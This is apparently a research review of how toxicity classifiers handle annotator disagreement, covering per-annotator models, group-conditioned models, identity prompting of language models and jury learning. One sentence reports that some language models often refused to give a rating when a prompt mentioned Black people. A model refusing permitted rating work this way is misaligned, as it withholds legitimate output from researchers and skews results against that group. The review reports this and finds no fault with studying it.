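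The researchers computed a disagreement score for each annotator. On a single text, the score is the share of the other annotators who gave a different answer. In the yes-or-no version of the invented example, annotator A scores 1 because all four of the others disagreed with her, and the others each score 0.25. An annotator's overall score is the average over all the texts that they and at least one other person labelled. The researchers also computed a sparsity score, which is the share of the dataset's texts that the annotator did not label.

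The researchers then fitted a regression to the algorithms' errors on answers that they had held back from training:

error = α + β₁ × disagreement + β₂ × sparsity + γ × test answers + remainder

Here α differs for each combination of algorithm and dataset, so the regression compares annotators within the same dataset and algorithm. The last named term adjusts for how many of an annotator's answers were in the test data. All three characteristics are measured in standard deviations from the dataset's average.

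The coefficient for disagreement was 0.025 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.016 to 0.033). The error is the squared difference between the predicted and actual answers, divided by the square of the rating scale's range. When both answers are a plain yes or no, the average error equals the share of wrong predictions, so an annotator one standard deviation above average in disagreement would get about 2.5 more wrong predictions per hundred answers than an average annotator.

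The effect is modest but consistent. It remained when the researchers left out any one of the six families of algorithms, and when they repeatedly resampled the datasets to check whether a few of them accounted for it.

Lowmanstone and colleagues had expected worse predictions for annotators who gave fewer answers, but the coefficient for sparsity was only 0.001 and was not statistically significant. This is mildly reassuring for annotators who label little, but it does not rule out worse predictions for small groups, because sparsity measures how much data the algorithms have about each annotator, not about each group. Annotator A could label as many texts as anyone else and still be the only deaf person in the pool.

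Some of the 0.025 in the disagreement result probably reflects noise in the labels. Careless annotators disagree with others more often, and if an annotator answers yes or no by tossing a coin, even the best possible model will be wrong half the time. The researchers relied on the original dataset builders to remove invalid answers, and they describe their results as correlations.

The second limit is that annotators who share a minority opinion need not share an identity. One annotator may dissent often because she is unusually strict about swearing, while a deaf annotator may disagree with the others only on the few comments about deafness. The deaf annotator's overall disagreement score would then be low, and an average over all her answers would hide any errors the model made in predicting her answers on those comments, where her judgment matters most. The study supports the general concern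 that these algorithms serve dissenters less well, but measuring the loss for targeted groups requires testing the model's predictions for their members on posts about their group.

### Why predictions may drift towards the common view

A shared encoder is one plausible cause. If 13 per cent of the answers come from deaf annotators, about 13 per cent of the terms in the training loss concern them. Most adjustments to the encoder will therefore improve predictions of hearing annotators' answers, and the encoder may lose distinctions that matter only to deaf annotators.

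Suppose, in the extreme case, that the encoder reduced each comment to a single number. Hearing annotators might rank open insults as most toxic, then jokes like the comedian's, then the backhanded compliments, then ordinary greetings. Deaf annotators would agree about the insults and greetings but rank the compliments above the jokes. Each output can shift, stretch or reverse the scale, but it cannot swap two items in the middle while leaving the ends in place. An output could therefore represent an annotator who is stricter about everything, but not one who is stricter about compliments and more lenient about jokes.

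BERT produces 768 numbers per text, which is more than enough to represent a second distinction. Whether training preserves that distinction depends on how many answers require it. If deaf annotators' unusual answers are rare, getting them wrong raises the training loss only slightly. None of the studies described here checked which distinctions the encoder had lost, so this is a hypothesis.

A shared text encoder cannot be the whole explanation, because Lowmanstone and colleagues found that the link between disagreement and error persisted without the five per-annotator models. But most of the other algorithms also use information from other annotators. One of the simple averages, for example, predicts that an annotator will give the mean of everyone else's ratings of the same text, which is bound to work badly for a dissenter. This use of other annotators' information may be the common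 cause, even where the algorithms don't share a text encoder.

Apart from any effect of borrowing, dissenters can also be harder to predict because their answers vary more. Suppose most annotators in a dataset call 8 per cent of comments toxic and one calls 25 per cent toxic. If a model uses only how often each person answers "toxic", its smallest possible squared error is about 0.07 for the typical annotator and 0.19 for the strict one. A simple model therefore makes larger errors on the strict annotator even if it treats everyone alike.

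One team in the 2023 competition, iLab, chose separate outputs to prevent training from ignoring minoritised annotators. It ranked 20th overall. Its F1 score against the majority labels of HS-Brexit was 55.8, well below the 84.2 that a program would get by labelling every tweet "not hate speech". Another team with a similar design also did badly. iLab's low scores suggest that its system had learned little about the texts in general. They do not show which annotators it predicted worst, because the ranking used the spread of all six annotators' answers and the organisers did not report how well iLab predicted the three Muslim annotators.

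### Predicting individuals in the 2025 competition

The third Learning with Disagreements competition had one task for predicting soft labels and another for predicting the answers of individual, anonymised annotators (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025, *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives*). The datasets covered sarcasm, irony, paraphrase and inference, but not toxicity, so the results concern the methods and not judgments of harm.

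The three best teams on soft labels all predicted individual annotators' answers first and then combined them. Two used *in-context learning*, which means giving a language model examples in its prompt. The winning team gave its model the new text and as many of an annotator's previous answers as would fit, and asked for that annotator's answer. The team had also trained the model further on the competition data and on more than 40 datasets with human disagreement. The runner-up used ten examples per annotator, and its paper, *DeMeVa at LeWiDi-2025* (Ignatev, Li and colleagues, 2025), reports that combining such predictions gave competitive soft labels.

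These examples can show directly how a person judges a certain kind of text, unlike the outputs of a per-annotator model. If annotator A had objected to several backhanded compliments before, a developer could include those answers when asking about the comment on the head teacher. A random selection of her answers might include none on comments about deafness.

Predicting individual annotators' labels proved difficult when there were many annotators. The organisers compared every system with a baseline that always gives a dataset's most common label. In the table, 0 is a perfect score, but the measures differ between rows, so scores are comparable only within a row.

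| Dataset | Annotators | Error of the best system | Error of the most common label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sarcasm | 872 | 0.156 | 0.239 |
| Irony | 506 | 0.289 | 0.316 |
| Paraphrase | 4 | 0.080 | 0.362 |
| Inference | 4 | 0.124 | 0.345 |

On irony, the best system wrongly predicted 28.9 per cent of individual annotators' answers, only 2.7 points better than a baseline program that ignores both the text and the annotator. No other team did significantly better than the baseline on irony. Across all four datasets, the baseline came fifth overall.

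Systems did better on the soft labels for the same irony data, where most entries beat the baseline. It is evidently easier to predict how divided people will be than to predict who will take which side. Predicting who will object matters more for a targeted group, because a system can predict that a fifth of readers will object without predicting that the deaf readers will be among them.

Predictions were much better on the paraphrase and inference data. The same four people had labelled almost all of it and written explanations for their answers, which the leading systems used. A moderation system has no annotator's explanation for a newly posted comment.

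Every annotator in the test data had also appeared in the training data. Leonardelli and colleagues note that the competition therefore did not measure how well systems handle people absent from the training data, which real applications are likely to require. Any per-annotator model used for moderation has the same limitation, because it has outputs only for the annotators it was trained on and not for the deaf readers who will see the comment on the news site.

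## Predicting the targeted group's own judgment

A *group-conditioned model*, unlike a per-annotator model, predicts how members of a stated group would label a text. It could in principle estimate how deaf readers in general would judge the comment about the head teacher. For a newly posted comment, a program must also identify which group the comment is about.

### Naming the group, then predicting its ratings

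Fleisig, Abebe and Klein (2023), in *When the Majority is Wrong*, trained one language model to name the targeted group and another to predict ratings. (Fleisig later led the study of spam filters described earlier.)

The rating model is RoBERTa, trained on the comments that annotators rated from 0 to 4 in *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives*. The researchers put a description of one annotator before each comment, with their demographic details and their answers to a short survey about their life online, including whether they consider toxic comments a problem. The model predicts that annotator's rating, so its prediction for the same comment can change with the description.

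GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, names the groups that a text targets, a task it learned from the Social Bias Inference Corpus. The program converts variants such as "Latinx folks" to one standard name and looks for annotators whose descriptions include that name. It treats these annotators as the targeted group and predicts a rating for each.

The descriptions limit which groups the program can serve. They include an annotator's race, gender and sexual orientation but not her disabilities, and how important religion is to her but not which religion she follows. For the comment about the head teacher, the program might correctly identify deaf people as the targeted group but find no matching annotator. The same would probably happen with a comment about Muslims.

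Fleisig and colleagues tested the program on ratings from members of the targeted group. They compared it with a baseline that was trained on average ratings and had no information about the annotators. The errors in the table are average distances between predicted and actual ratings, in points on the rating scale.

| Predicted quantity, group members only | Baseline | With demographics and survey answers |
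|---|---|---|
| One member's rating | 0.89 | 0.73 |
| Average rating of the members | 0.76 | 0.59 |
| Ratings of comments that members found offensive | 0.96 | 0.80 |

The last row covers comments that members rated at 1 or higher on average. An error of 0.80 is still large, because it is most of the distance between "not at all" and the next point on the scale. The errors do not show whether the program rated these comments too low or too high. Fleisig and colleagues give no separate figure for comments that members found harmless, where amplified harm would appear.

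They propose using the program to flag comments on which the targeted group disagrees with the majority, but they do not report how often it finds one. The average error does not measure this. Suppose members and non-members agree on 90 of 100 comments and differ by two points on the other ten. A model that always predicts the non-members' rating would miss all ten disagreements, but its average error for members would be only 0.2, well below 0.59.

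Transgender annotators were among the five demographic groups with the highest errors, but the size of their error is unclear. Fleisig and colleagues write that it was above 1.24 for all five groups, but their detailed results list 1.24 only for politically liberal annotators. They list 0.73 for transgender annotators, which would be close to the average of 0.69 for all annotators. If the detailed results are right, politics matters more, since the error for conservatives was 0.37.

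### One part for the annotator's group, another for the target

Gupta and colleagues give the annotator's group and the targeted group separate parts in the model. For a text *x*, an annotator from group *a* and a targeted group *t*, the model first computes

z = h(x) + Wₐeₐ + Wₜeₜ

Here *h(x)* is the text encoder's list of numbers, as before, and *e*ₐ and *e*ₜ are shorter lists that the model learns for the two groups. The matrices *W*ₐ and *W*ₜ convert the shorter lists to the same length as *h(x)*. Each annotator group and each targeted group also has its own output layer, *g*ₐ or *g*ₜ, and the model adds their results:

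score = gₐ(z) + gₜ(z)

A final step turns the scores into probabilities of "toxic" and "not toxic".

The sums make better use of scarce labels. The researchers used four racial groups from the Measuring Hate Speech corpus, a collection of social media posts, giving 16 pairs of annotator group and target group. Asian annotators gave only 621 labels to posts about Asian people, too few to train a separate output for that pair. With the sums, the part for Asian annotators learns from all 3,530 of their labels, and the part for posts about Asian people learns from all 7,394 labels on those posts.

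A plain sum of text, annotator and target could not represent a reaction specific to one's own group. If deaf annotators were stricter about posts on deafness, the model would have to treat them as equally strict about everything else. The output layers avoid this because, if *g*ₐ is linear with weights *u*ₐ, the score contains the product *u*ₐ · *W*ₜ*e*ₜ, which depends on both the annotator's group and the target group. But that product is the same for every post about deafness, so it would change the scores of the backhanded compliments and the comedian's jokes by the same amount. To separate them, the deaf annotators' output layer must also use the relevant text features in *h(x)*.

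Gupta and colleagues tested how well the model predicted annotators' labels of posts about their own group, such as Black annotators' labels of posts about Black people. They report macro-F1, which here gives each group equal weight and has a maximum of 1. For the second column of results, a program had to detect the target.

| Model | Target given | Target detected |
|---|---|---|
| Additive parts, trained on individual labels | 0.65 | 0.59 |
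| Additive parts, trained on one label per group | 0.64 | 0.57 |
| Annotator's group described in the text | 0.55 | 0.49 |
| Targeted group only | 0.49 | 0.45 |

The third model follows the approach of Fleisig and colleagues but has no survey answers, so the comparison does not show that the additive model beats their full program. The baseline may also have been weaker than necessary. It was the only model whose text encoder changed during training, and Gupta and colleagues trained all their models with a learning rate (the size of each training step) at least 20 times larger than developers usually use to adjust a whole encoder of this kind. Large steps can erase what the encoder learned in earlier training.

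Even the best model missed many posts that members called toxic:

| Group | Labels on posts about own group | Recall, target given | Recall, target detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | 621 | 0.53 | 0.49 |
| Latinx | 700 | 0.55 | 0.44 |
| White | 7,825 | 0.57 | 0.53 |
| Black | 2,292 | 0.70 | 0.64 |

The model failed to predict 47 per cent of the toxic labels that Asian annotators gave to posts about Asian people. A shortage of ingroup labels does not fully explain the misses, because recall was also low for white annotators, who supplied more than two thirds of those labels. The figures for the two smallest groups are uncertain. The test set contained a fifth of the posts, with about 124 labels by Asian annotators on posts about Asian people. Even if all of these labels were toxic, the margin of error would be about nine points either way. Gupta and colleagues report a margin of one point,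 but it reflects only how much the results changed when they retrained the model.

The model also made the opposite error, flagging posts that the group's own annotators had called harmless. The version trained on one label per group had a precision of 0.73, so roughly a quarter of the posts it flagged were errors of this kind.

### When a program has to detect the target

The dataset that Fleisig and colleagues used does not record which groups the comments target, so they used a GPT-2 model to predict them. To check the model, they labelled 100 comments by hand. Its list of groups matched theirs exactly for 58 per cent of the comments and at least partly for 81 per cent. With so few comments, the first figure could be off by about ten percentage points. The groups the model missed were most often racial (33 per cent) or religious (23 per cent).

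Gupta and colleagues trained a detector to recognise only their four racial groups. It recognised 87 per cent of posts about Black people, 82 per cent for Latinx people, 81 per cent for Asian people and 77 per cent for white people. These rates may overstate its accuracy, because the underlying counts add up to the entire dataset, which presumably includes the posts used to train it. The task was also easier than real moderation, where most comments target nobody and any group can be targeted.

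The detector's mistakes were lopsided. Of the 7,394 labels on posts about Asian people, 1,147 belonged to posts that the detector classified as being about white people. The model would then predict how white annotators judge those posts, so for roughly one post in six about Asian people, the method would replace the targeted group's judgment with an outgroup's. Only 61 per cent of all labels on posts classified as being about white people belonged to posts that were about them.

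A test can miss such mistakes if nobody has recorded which group each comment targets, because the detector's output then determines both whose ratings the model predicts and whose ratings count as correct. If the detector labels a comment about Asian people as being about Black people, the test compares the prediction with Black annotators' ratings and counts a good match as a success. This problem affects the results of Fleisig and colleagues and a second test by Gupta and colleagues on the same dataset, in which the additive model trained on one label per group scored 0.68 and the text-description baseline scored 0.60.

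### Does group membership add anything?

Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues (2023) found in *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation* that demographic information contributes little once a model has data on individual annotators. They added layers to a per-annotator model, between the shared encoder and the individual outputs, so that annotators of the same gender, for example, shared a layer. They repeated this for age, education and sexual orientation, using 111,780 ratings by 5,002 people from the dataset that Fleisig and colleagues used.

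They also built a control version in which they shuffled annotators into random groups of about the same sizes. If knowing the real groups helps, the real groups should beat the random ones. They did not:

| Annotators | No groups | Real groups | Random groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 68.0 | 67.7 | 67.6 |
| Women | 62.2 | 62.3 | 62.4 |
| Non-binary people | 56.3 | 56.8 | 58.0 |

The scores are macro-F1 on a scale of 0 to 100, and no difference was statistically significant. But the study could not have detected a modest benefit for the smallest groups. Only 23 annotators were non-binary, and the scores for them varied by six or seven points between runs. The researchers did not test race.

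The *ecological fallacy* in the title is the mistake of assuming that what is true of a group on average is true of each member. Deaf annotators may object to backhanded compliments more often than hearing annotators, but a particular deaf annotator may not mind them.

In *Beyond Demographics*, Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) trained the language model Llama 3 8B on five datasets covering offensiveness, chatbot safety, politeness, intimacy and sentiment. Along with each text, they gave the model the annotator's demographics, an ID number, both or neither. Demographics slightly improved predictions of how annotators in the training data would rate new texts, and ID numbers improved them much more. Adding demographics to the ID number brought no further gain. For annotators absent from the training data, demographics were almost useless.

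The researchers then found that demographic information improved predictions most for annotators whose combination of age, gender, race and education was unique in the test data. There was no consistent gain for annotators who shared a common profile with many others. The model had evidently used unusual profiles to identify individual annotators and predict their ratings from how each one tended to rate.

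The same thing could have happened in the study by Fleisig and colleagues. Fewer than 9 per cent of their combinations of demographics and survey answers belonged to more than one annotator. They seem to have split their data by comment, so most annotators in the test would also have appeared in training. Adding a single characteristic, which cannot identify anybody, did not reduce the error. Across all annotators, the error was 0.88 with the text alone, 0.88 with the annotator's race added and 1.0 with LGBT status added. It fell to 0.79 with the full demographics and to 0.69 when the survey answers were also included.

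The error rose to 0.92 when Fleisig and colleagues gave their model annotators' identification numbers. This seems to contradict the explanation above, because a number identifies each annotator exactly. Fleisig and colleagues suspect that their language model uses arbitrary numbers poorly and descriptions in words better. That is plausible, because jury learning, an earlier system with a different design, reached an error of 0.61 on the same dataset with demographics and identification numbers, compared with 0.80 for theirs.

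### How both findings can be true

Information about annotators' group membership can greatly improve predictions for posts about the group while barely changing average accuracy over all posts. Suppose that one text in a hundred is a backhanded compliment about deafness, and that 13 per cent of annotators are deaf. Under the probabilities assumed earlier, a model without information about who is deaf is most accurate if it predicts "not toxic" for everyone, which is correct for 63.5 per cent of the answers to these compliments. A model given this information predicts "toxic" for the deaf annotators and is correct for 71.3 per cent. If predictions for the other texts do not improve, overall accuracy rises by less than 0.1 percentage points, although accuracy for deaf annotators' answers to the compliments rises from 20 to 80 per cent.

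Neither study led by Orlikowski matched texts to annotators' groups, and the 2023 paper predicts that modelling groups will help more when the texts concern those groups. The failure to find an average benefit therefore does not rule out a large benefit on posts about the targeted group.

Orlikowski and colleagues also used a different comparison in their 2023 study, where they tested whether group membership improves a model that already has each annotator's past ratings. If those ratings show that annotator A objected to several backhanded compliments, the model does not need the information that she is deaf to predict her response to another. But a news site has no such ratings from most deaf readers, so their group may be the only relevant information the model has about them.

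A group's average judgment is easier to predict than its members' individual answers. If 80 per cent of deaf readers object to a comment, a model that predicts 0.8 is exactly right about the group, but predicting "toxic" for each reader would be wrong for one in five. Inferring an individual's judgment from the group average is an ecological fallacy, but a moderation system designed to predict how deaf readers in general would react needs only the average.

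Gupta and colleagues' results are the best evidence that knowing an annotator's group helps predict their judgments of posts about that group, because four broad racial categories cannot identify individual annotators. Adding the annotator's group to the targeted group as an input raised macro-F1 from 0.49 to 0.65, but part of that increase must have another cause. White annotators gave 76 per cent of the labels on posts about white people, so a model given only the targeted group would already have learned mostly white annotators' judgments of those posts. Adding the annotator's group should therefore have changed little for white annotators, but their recall rose from 0.40 to 0.57, almost as much as for Asian and Latinx annotators. The model given both groups was evidently better in general, perhaps because of its extra output layers.

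Gupta and colleagues did not compare their model with a per-annotator model or with a version that used randomly shuffled groups, like the control in the 2023 study by Orlikowski and colleagues. The shuffled version would show how much of the gain comes from group membership. None of these studies ran the most direct test, which would exclude all ratings by some members of a group from training and then predict those members' ratings of posts about the group, with and without their group membership as an input.

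### Asking a language model to answer as a group member

Another method, *identity prompting*, requires no training on annotators' labels. A developer tells a language model to answer as a member of a group would, such as a deaf reader. Sun, Choi and colleagues (2023) tried this with nine models in *Sociodemographic Prompting is Not Yet an Effective Approach for Simulating Subjective Judgments*, asking questions such as "How offensive does a White person think the following text is?"

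When the prompt named no identity, the models' ratings were closer to white annotators' averages than to those of Black or Asian annotators. Naming a group did not reliably correct this. It helped GPT-3.5 predict how offensive Black annotators found Reddit comments but made no difference to GPT-4, and it made both models worse at predicting Black annotators' politeness ratings. Some models often refused to give a rating when the prompt mentioned Black people.

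Chance may explain part of this pattern, as with the small groups in *DICES*, because an average of one or two ratings fluctuates more than an average of six. In *LLM-as-a-Demographic*, Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini (2026) checked for this by comparing groups with equal numbers of annotators per text. The gaps shrank, but models trained to follow instructions still came closest to white annotators' ratings.

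Occhipinti and colleagues tested 23 open models on offensiveness, politeness and intimacy. Instead of comparing averages, they compared the whole spread of a group's ratings with the probabilities that a model gave to the five points of the scale. Their similarity score is

s = 1 − D / 4

where *D* measures how much probability has to move, and how many steps along the scale, to turn one spread into the other. A score of 1 means that the two are identical.

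When the prompt told instruction-following models to answer as a Black annotator, their similarity to Black annotators' offensiveness ratings *fell* by 0.074. That is equivalent to moving about 30 per cent of the probability one step further away. For a Black woman, the fall was 0.087. The models' ratings shifted as follows, on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Identity in the prompt | Group's real difference from the average rating | Shift in the models' ratings |
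|---|---|---|
| Black | +0.052 | +0.080 |
| Asian | −0.003 | +0.010 |
| White | −0.018 | −0.026 |
| Woman | +0.003 | +0.039 |
| Man | +0.006 | −0.004 |

Occhipinti and colleagues conclude that the prompt brings out a stereotype of the group. The result for women supports this conclusion best, because women's ratings barely differed from the average, yet the models predicted stricter ones. For Black annotators, the models predicted the correct direction of the difference but overstated its size by about half.

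Similarity fell because the models must already have rated the comments too high, so any upward shift took them further from people's ratings. The exaggeration alone does not explain the fall, because a model that started at the overall average, 0.052 below Black annotators' average, and moved up by 0.080 would end only 0.028 above it. The more an identity raised the offensiveness ratings, the more similarity fell (a correlation of −0.93 across models and prompts). A platform that used these predictions would tend to amplify harm by flagging comments on Black readers' behalf that those readers find acceptable.

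By contrast, in base models, which have learned to continue text but not to follow instructions, naming an identity in the prompt lowered most of the offensiveness ratings. These had also been too high, and the change brought them closer to the ratings of nearly every group. This looks more like a general correction than knowledge of each group's views. Neither study matched comments to the group named in the prompt, so they don't show how well a model imitates people's judgments of posts about their own group.

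In *Algorithmic Fairness in NLP*, Gajewska, Derbent and colleagues (2025) gave Gemini 2.0 Flash, a Google model, 1,200 Toxigen statements about six groups and told it to answer either as a member of the targeted group or as an outsider. The table gives the share of hateful statements it missed.

| Targeted group | Answering as a member | Answering as an outsider | No identity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black people | 42% | 44% | 33% |
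| Mexican people | 70% | 73% | 62% |
| Muslims | 59% | 61% | 48% |
| Jewish people | 60% | 60% | 50% |
| LGBTQ people | 65% | 75% | 60% |
| Women | 60% | 69% | 46% |

Gajewska and colleagues emphasise that prompting the model with a group member's identity usually worked better than prompting it with an outsider's. But the model missed the least hate, and had the highest F1 score for all six groups, when the prompt contained no identity. Some of the differences between member and outsider are also tiny. For statements about Black people, the difference amounts to two out of about 90.

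The researchers then had the models write a detailed character based on Wikipedia articles before judging each statement. One was a devout Catholic from a small town who favoured stricter border controls. This generally improved the scores, but for statements about Black and Mexican people, Gemini scored better when playing a white person than when playing a member of the targeted group. A detailed character has opinions that many members of the group do not share, and those opinions may affect the answer more than the identity does.

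None of these scores measures agreement with the targeted groups, because the reference labels came from crowd workers who were not matched to the groups the statements targeted. If Muslim readers saw hate that the crowd workers missed, a model that agreed with the Muslim readers would score lower.

### Few labels, privacy and differences of opinion

The groups that most need such a model tend to supply the fewest labels for it. Asian annotators' labels of posts about Asian people made up 1.2 per cent of the data that Gupta and colleagues used, and the researchers excluded three other racial groups because they had too few labels. Sharing parts of the model between groups helps it learn from fewer labels, but cannot reveal a reaction that a group's few annotators never had occasion to express.

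Describing each annotator in more detail improves predictions but reduces the annotator's privacy. The combinations of details that improved Fleisig and colleagues' predictions are so specific that they could identify annotators. They found that race, use of social media and opinion on whether toxic posts are a problem predicted ratings as well as the full set of demographics did. Collecting only these three would spare annotators questions about their sexual orientation or gender identity, but without those answers nobody can tell which annotators are gay or transgender and compare their judgments with everyone else's. Gupta and colleagues' model needs only the annotator's group and no survey. But Fleisig and colleagues point out that members of a group may be unable to identify themselves safely in a country that persecutes them.

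Predicting one judgment per group also hides the disagreement among its members. Gupta and colleagues kept individual labels partly for this reason, although doing so raised macro-F1 by only 0.01 over training on one label per group. Fleisig and colleagues had their program also predict the variance of members' ratings. The error fell from 1.69 to 1.22, which is still too high for the prediction to be of much use for a single comment. If two members rate a comment 1 and 3, the variance is 1 or 2, depending on the formula, so an error of 1.22 could make them look unanimous.

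Both Fleisig and colleagues and Occhipinti and colleagues warn against replacing annotators from the group with predictions. Fleisig and colleagues suggest using predictions to choose the comments for which a community's own ratings would be most valuable. If a model predicted that deaf readers would object to the comment about the head teacher, the news site could ask several deaf people to rate it.

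## Combining predicted judgments into one decision

A group-conditioned model might correctly predict that 80 per cent of deaf readers and 30 per cent of hearing readers would call the comment about the head teacher toxic. The news site still has to publish the comment or reject it. A *combining rule* turns the predictions into one decision, and it can discard the deaf readers' judgment as completely as a majority vote among annotators does.

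### A weighted sum and a threshold

Most combining rules fit one formula. If *p*ᵍ is the predicted share of group *g* that would call a text toxic, and *w*ᵍ is the weight that the operator gives to that group, then

score = Σ wᵍpᵍ

The weights add up to 1, and the program flags the text if the score reaches a chosen threshold. Gupta and colleagues write their rule in much the same way and let the weights depend on the targeted group. Training does not use the weights, so an operator can change them without retraining the model.

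With only two groups and a weight of *w* for deaf readers, the backhanded compliments score 0.3 + 0.5*w*. Jokes like the deaf comedian's, which 30 per cent of deaf readers and 80 per cent of hearing readers would call toxic, score 0.8 − 0.5*w*. The last three columns show what the program flags at different thresholds:

| Weight of deaf readers | Score, compliments | Score, jokes | Threshold 0.35 | Threshold 0.5 | Threshold 0.7 |
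|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.13 (share of the pool) | 0.365 | 0.735 | Both | Jokes | Jokes |
| 0.5 (equal weight) | 0.55 | 0.55 | Both | Both | Neither |
| 1 (full weight) | 0.8 | 0.3 | Compliments | Compliments | Compliments |

If the predictions for deaf and hearing readers are weighted by each group's share of the pool, the compliments score 0.365, the same as they would with a classifier trained on soft labels. At a threshold of 0.5, the program doesn't flag them, and a majority vote usually wouldn't either. Modelling the two groups separately then doesn't change the decision.

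Equal weight corrects the missed harm but not the amplified harm. The compliments and the jokes get the same score, so no threshold can separate them. The compliments score higher than the jokes only when deaf readers' judgments get more than half the weight. At a threshold of 0.5, those judgments need a weight above 0.6 for both decisions to match the opinion of most deaf readers.

Thresholds can also override the weights. If a platform removes only comments that score above 0.9, the compliments stay up even when deaf readers have full weight, because only 80% of deaf readers object to them.

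One option that Gupta and colleagues list gives every annotator group the same weight, so the result depends on how the developer divides people into groups. If a dataset has three groups of hearing people and one of deaf people, deaf readers get a quarter of the weight and the compliments score 0.425, which is below 0.5 again. Other options base the weights on a platform's policy or on annotators' expertise. Gupta and colleagues gave the targeted group full weight in all their tests, so their results do not show how many decisions would change with different weights.

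Full weight also depends on identifying the target correctly. A detector might classify the comment about the head teacher as being about women because it praises how "she" speaks. If women in the pool are as likely to be deaf as men, and sex makes no other difference, the compliments' score falls from 0.8 to 0.365 and the jokes' score rises from 0.3 to 0.735, which cancels the benefit of the extra weight. The error is worse if the wrongly chosen group is unusually tolerant of the abuse, as some white readers may be of posts that attack Asian people. Weights based on pool shares avoid this risk because they do not depend on the target. A compromise is to divide the weight between groups according to the detector's confidence in each. If it assigned a probability of 0.7 to deaf people and 0.3 to women, the compliments would score about 0.67.

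### Voting over the model's outputs

The standard per-annotator model ends with a majority vote. *Dealing with Disagreements* explains that nobody has been assigned to rate a new text, so the vote includes the predicted answer of every annotator in the dataset, which makes it equivalent to a very large panel. If 13 annotators are deaf and 87 are hearing, a perfectly accurate model might give each deaf annotator a 0.8 chance of calling a comment toxic and each hearing annotator a 0.3 chance. Rounding these to yes or no gives 13 votes for "toxic" and 87 against. The model therefore never labels the comment toxic, although a real panel of five would have done so about a quarter of the time.

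Averaging the outputs before rounding keeps the 30 per cent chance that a hearing annotator objects and gives 0.365, but the decision at a threshold of 0.5 is the same. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* lists this kind of averaging as a limitation of its own test. Belay and colleagues' method waits until the final prediction to combine labels, which they present as an advantage. An operator can then choose a rule other than a vote.

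### Jury learning

Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022), in *Jury Learning*, proposed a system in which the operator sets the weights openly, by deciding who sits on an imaginary jury. (Gordon also led the study of annotators' primary labels described earlier.)

The system needs a model of every annotator. Gordon and colleagues trained theirs on the survey of 17,280 people from *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives*, and based the model's design on recommender systems that predict how a customer would rate a film. The model combines numbers that represent the text, the individual annotator and the groups she belongs to. The group numbers help when she has rated only 20 comments, because the model can draw on other members' ratings. Her individual numbers represent how she differs from those members.

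On comments absent from the training data, the predictions were off by an average of 0.61 points on a scale from 0 to 4. The average error was 0.81 for a version without the individual's own numbers and 0.90 for an ordinary classifier, which predicts the same rating for everyone. Among the racial groups compared in the paper, the error fell most for Black annotators, from 1.12 with the ordinary classifier to 0.65. These averages cover comments on every subject, not only those about the annotators' own groups.

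The operator then describes the seats on the jury, of which there are twelve by default. A seat can be for any Black juror, for instance, or for a Black LGBTQ+ woman. For each new comment, the system takes four steps:

1. It picks an annotator at random from the dataset for each seat, among those who fit the description.
2. It predicts the rating that each of these twelve jurors would give, and averages the ratings.
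3. It repeats both steps with newly drawn juries, 100 times in the experiments.
4. It takes the median of the 100 averages as the verdict.

In the experiments, a comment counted as toxic if its verdict was 1 ("slightly toxic") or more. The median limits the influence of an unusual jury or bad predictions for a few annotators. It does not help when the model makes the same mistake about most members of a group, because every jury then contains the mistake.

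Each jury averages its ratings instead of counting votes, so four jurors who rate a comment at 3 can outweigh eight who rate it at 0. This may help a small group on the comments that hurt it most. Mild objections count for less, so a comment passes if eight jurors rate it at 1 and four rate it at 0.

Each jury seat adds one twelfth to a group's weight. A jury that reflected the pool in the invented example would have one or two deaf members. At a threshold of 0.5, it would need five deaf members to flag the compliments and eight to clear the comedian's joke. Gordon and colleagues built a search for the smallest change to the jury that would reverse a verdict.

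The jury's makeup can also depend on the comment. In an example from the paper, six of the twelve seats go to women if a tweet contains "#metoo" and to Black jurors if it contains "#blm". Keywords like these would miss most comments about a group, including the one about the head teacher, so a conditional jury needs a target detector too.

Gordon and colleagues asked 18 moderators of online communities, most of them from Discord, to choose juries for a hypothetical platform. Each moderator looked at sample comments and filled twelve seats, choosing jurors by race, gender and politics. The researchers could analyse 16 of the juries. About three quarters of the jurors were non-white, 2.9 times the share in the original dataset, where 26 per cent of an average comment's annotators were non-white.

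On average, 13.6 per cent of decisions differed from those of an ordinary classifier trained on combined labels. Pairs of annotators disagreed more often on comments where the decisions differed (about 46.4 per cent of the time) than on the rest (37.2 per cent).

The moderators' choice of jurors may not account for all of the 13.6 per cent. The jury system and the ordinary classifier are different models, so they would disagree about some comments even if the jury matched the original annotators. Running the jury system with such a jury would isolate the effect of the moderators' choices. The percentage also counts changes in both directions, and a changed decision may not be closer to the judgment of the people the comment is about.

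A diverse jury can still give a targeted group little influence. The moderators' twelve-seat juries included 5.7 racial categories on average, which leaves about two seats for each. Suppose a comment attacks one of these groups, and 80 per cent of the group's members find it toxic, compared with 30 per cent of everyone else. Giving the group two seats raises the score from 0.3 to only 0.38. Ten of the 16 moderators said they had prioritised groups that the sample comments targeted, but a fixed jury has to divide its seats among all of these groups.

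### Showing the split or asking a person

An operator can look at the predictions before deciding. Jury learning shows how each juror would vote and how many of the resampled juries would reach the same result. In a sample output from the paper, 8 of 12 jurors call a comment toxic, while 85 per cent of the resampled juries do. The two figures are easy to confuse, and a moderator who mistook the second for a share of people would overestimate how widely readers object.

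Several researchers propose sending disputed posts to human moderators. In the experiments for *Dealing with Disagreements*, the spread of a model's predicted answers matched annotators' actual disagreement better than the usual measures of classifier confidence did. The paper suggests using this spread to decide when a program should leave a decision to a person. *A Collaborative Content Moderation Framework for Toxicity Detection* (2024) describes a model that learns to predict toxicity and disagreement together. It estimates the uncertainty of both predictions with conformal prediction, a method that uses a model's errors on held-back examples to put a margin around new predictions. Moderators choose how much disagreement triggers a review.

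Total disagreement is a poor measure of a small group's objections. Suppose that 80 per cent of deaf readers but only 2 per cent of hearing readers find a comment toxic, perhaps because it uses an insult that few hearing people know. Two annotators picked at random from the pool would disagree about it 21 per cent of the time, compared with 46 per cent for the backhanded compliments. If the program sends comments to a moderator only when predicted disagreement exceeds 40 per cent, no moderator will review the insult, even though the two groups disagree more about it than about the compliments.

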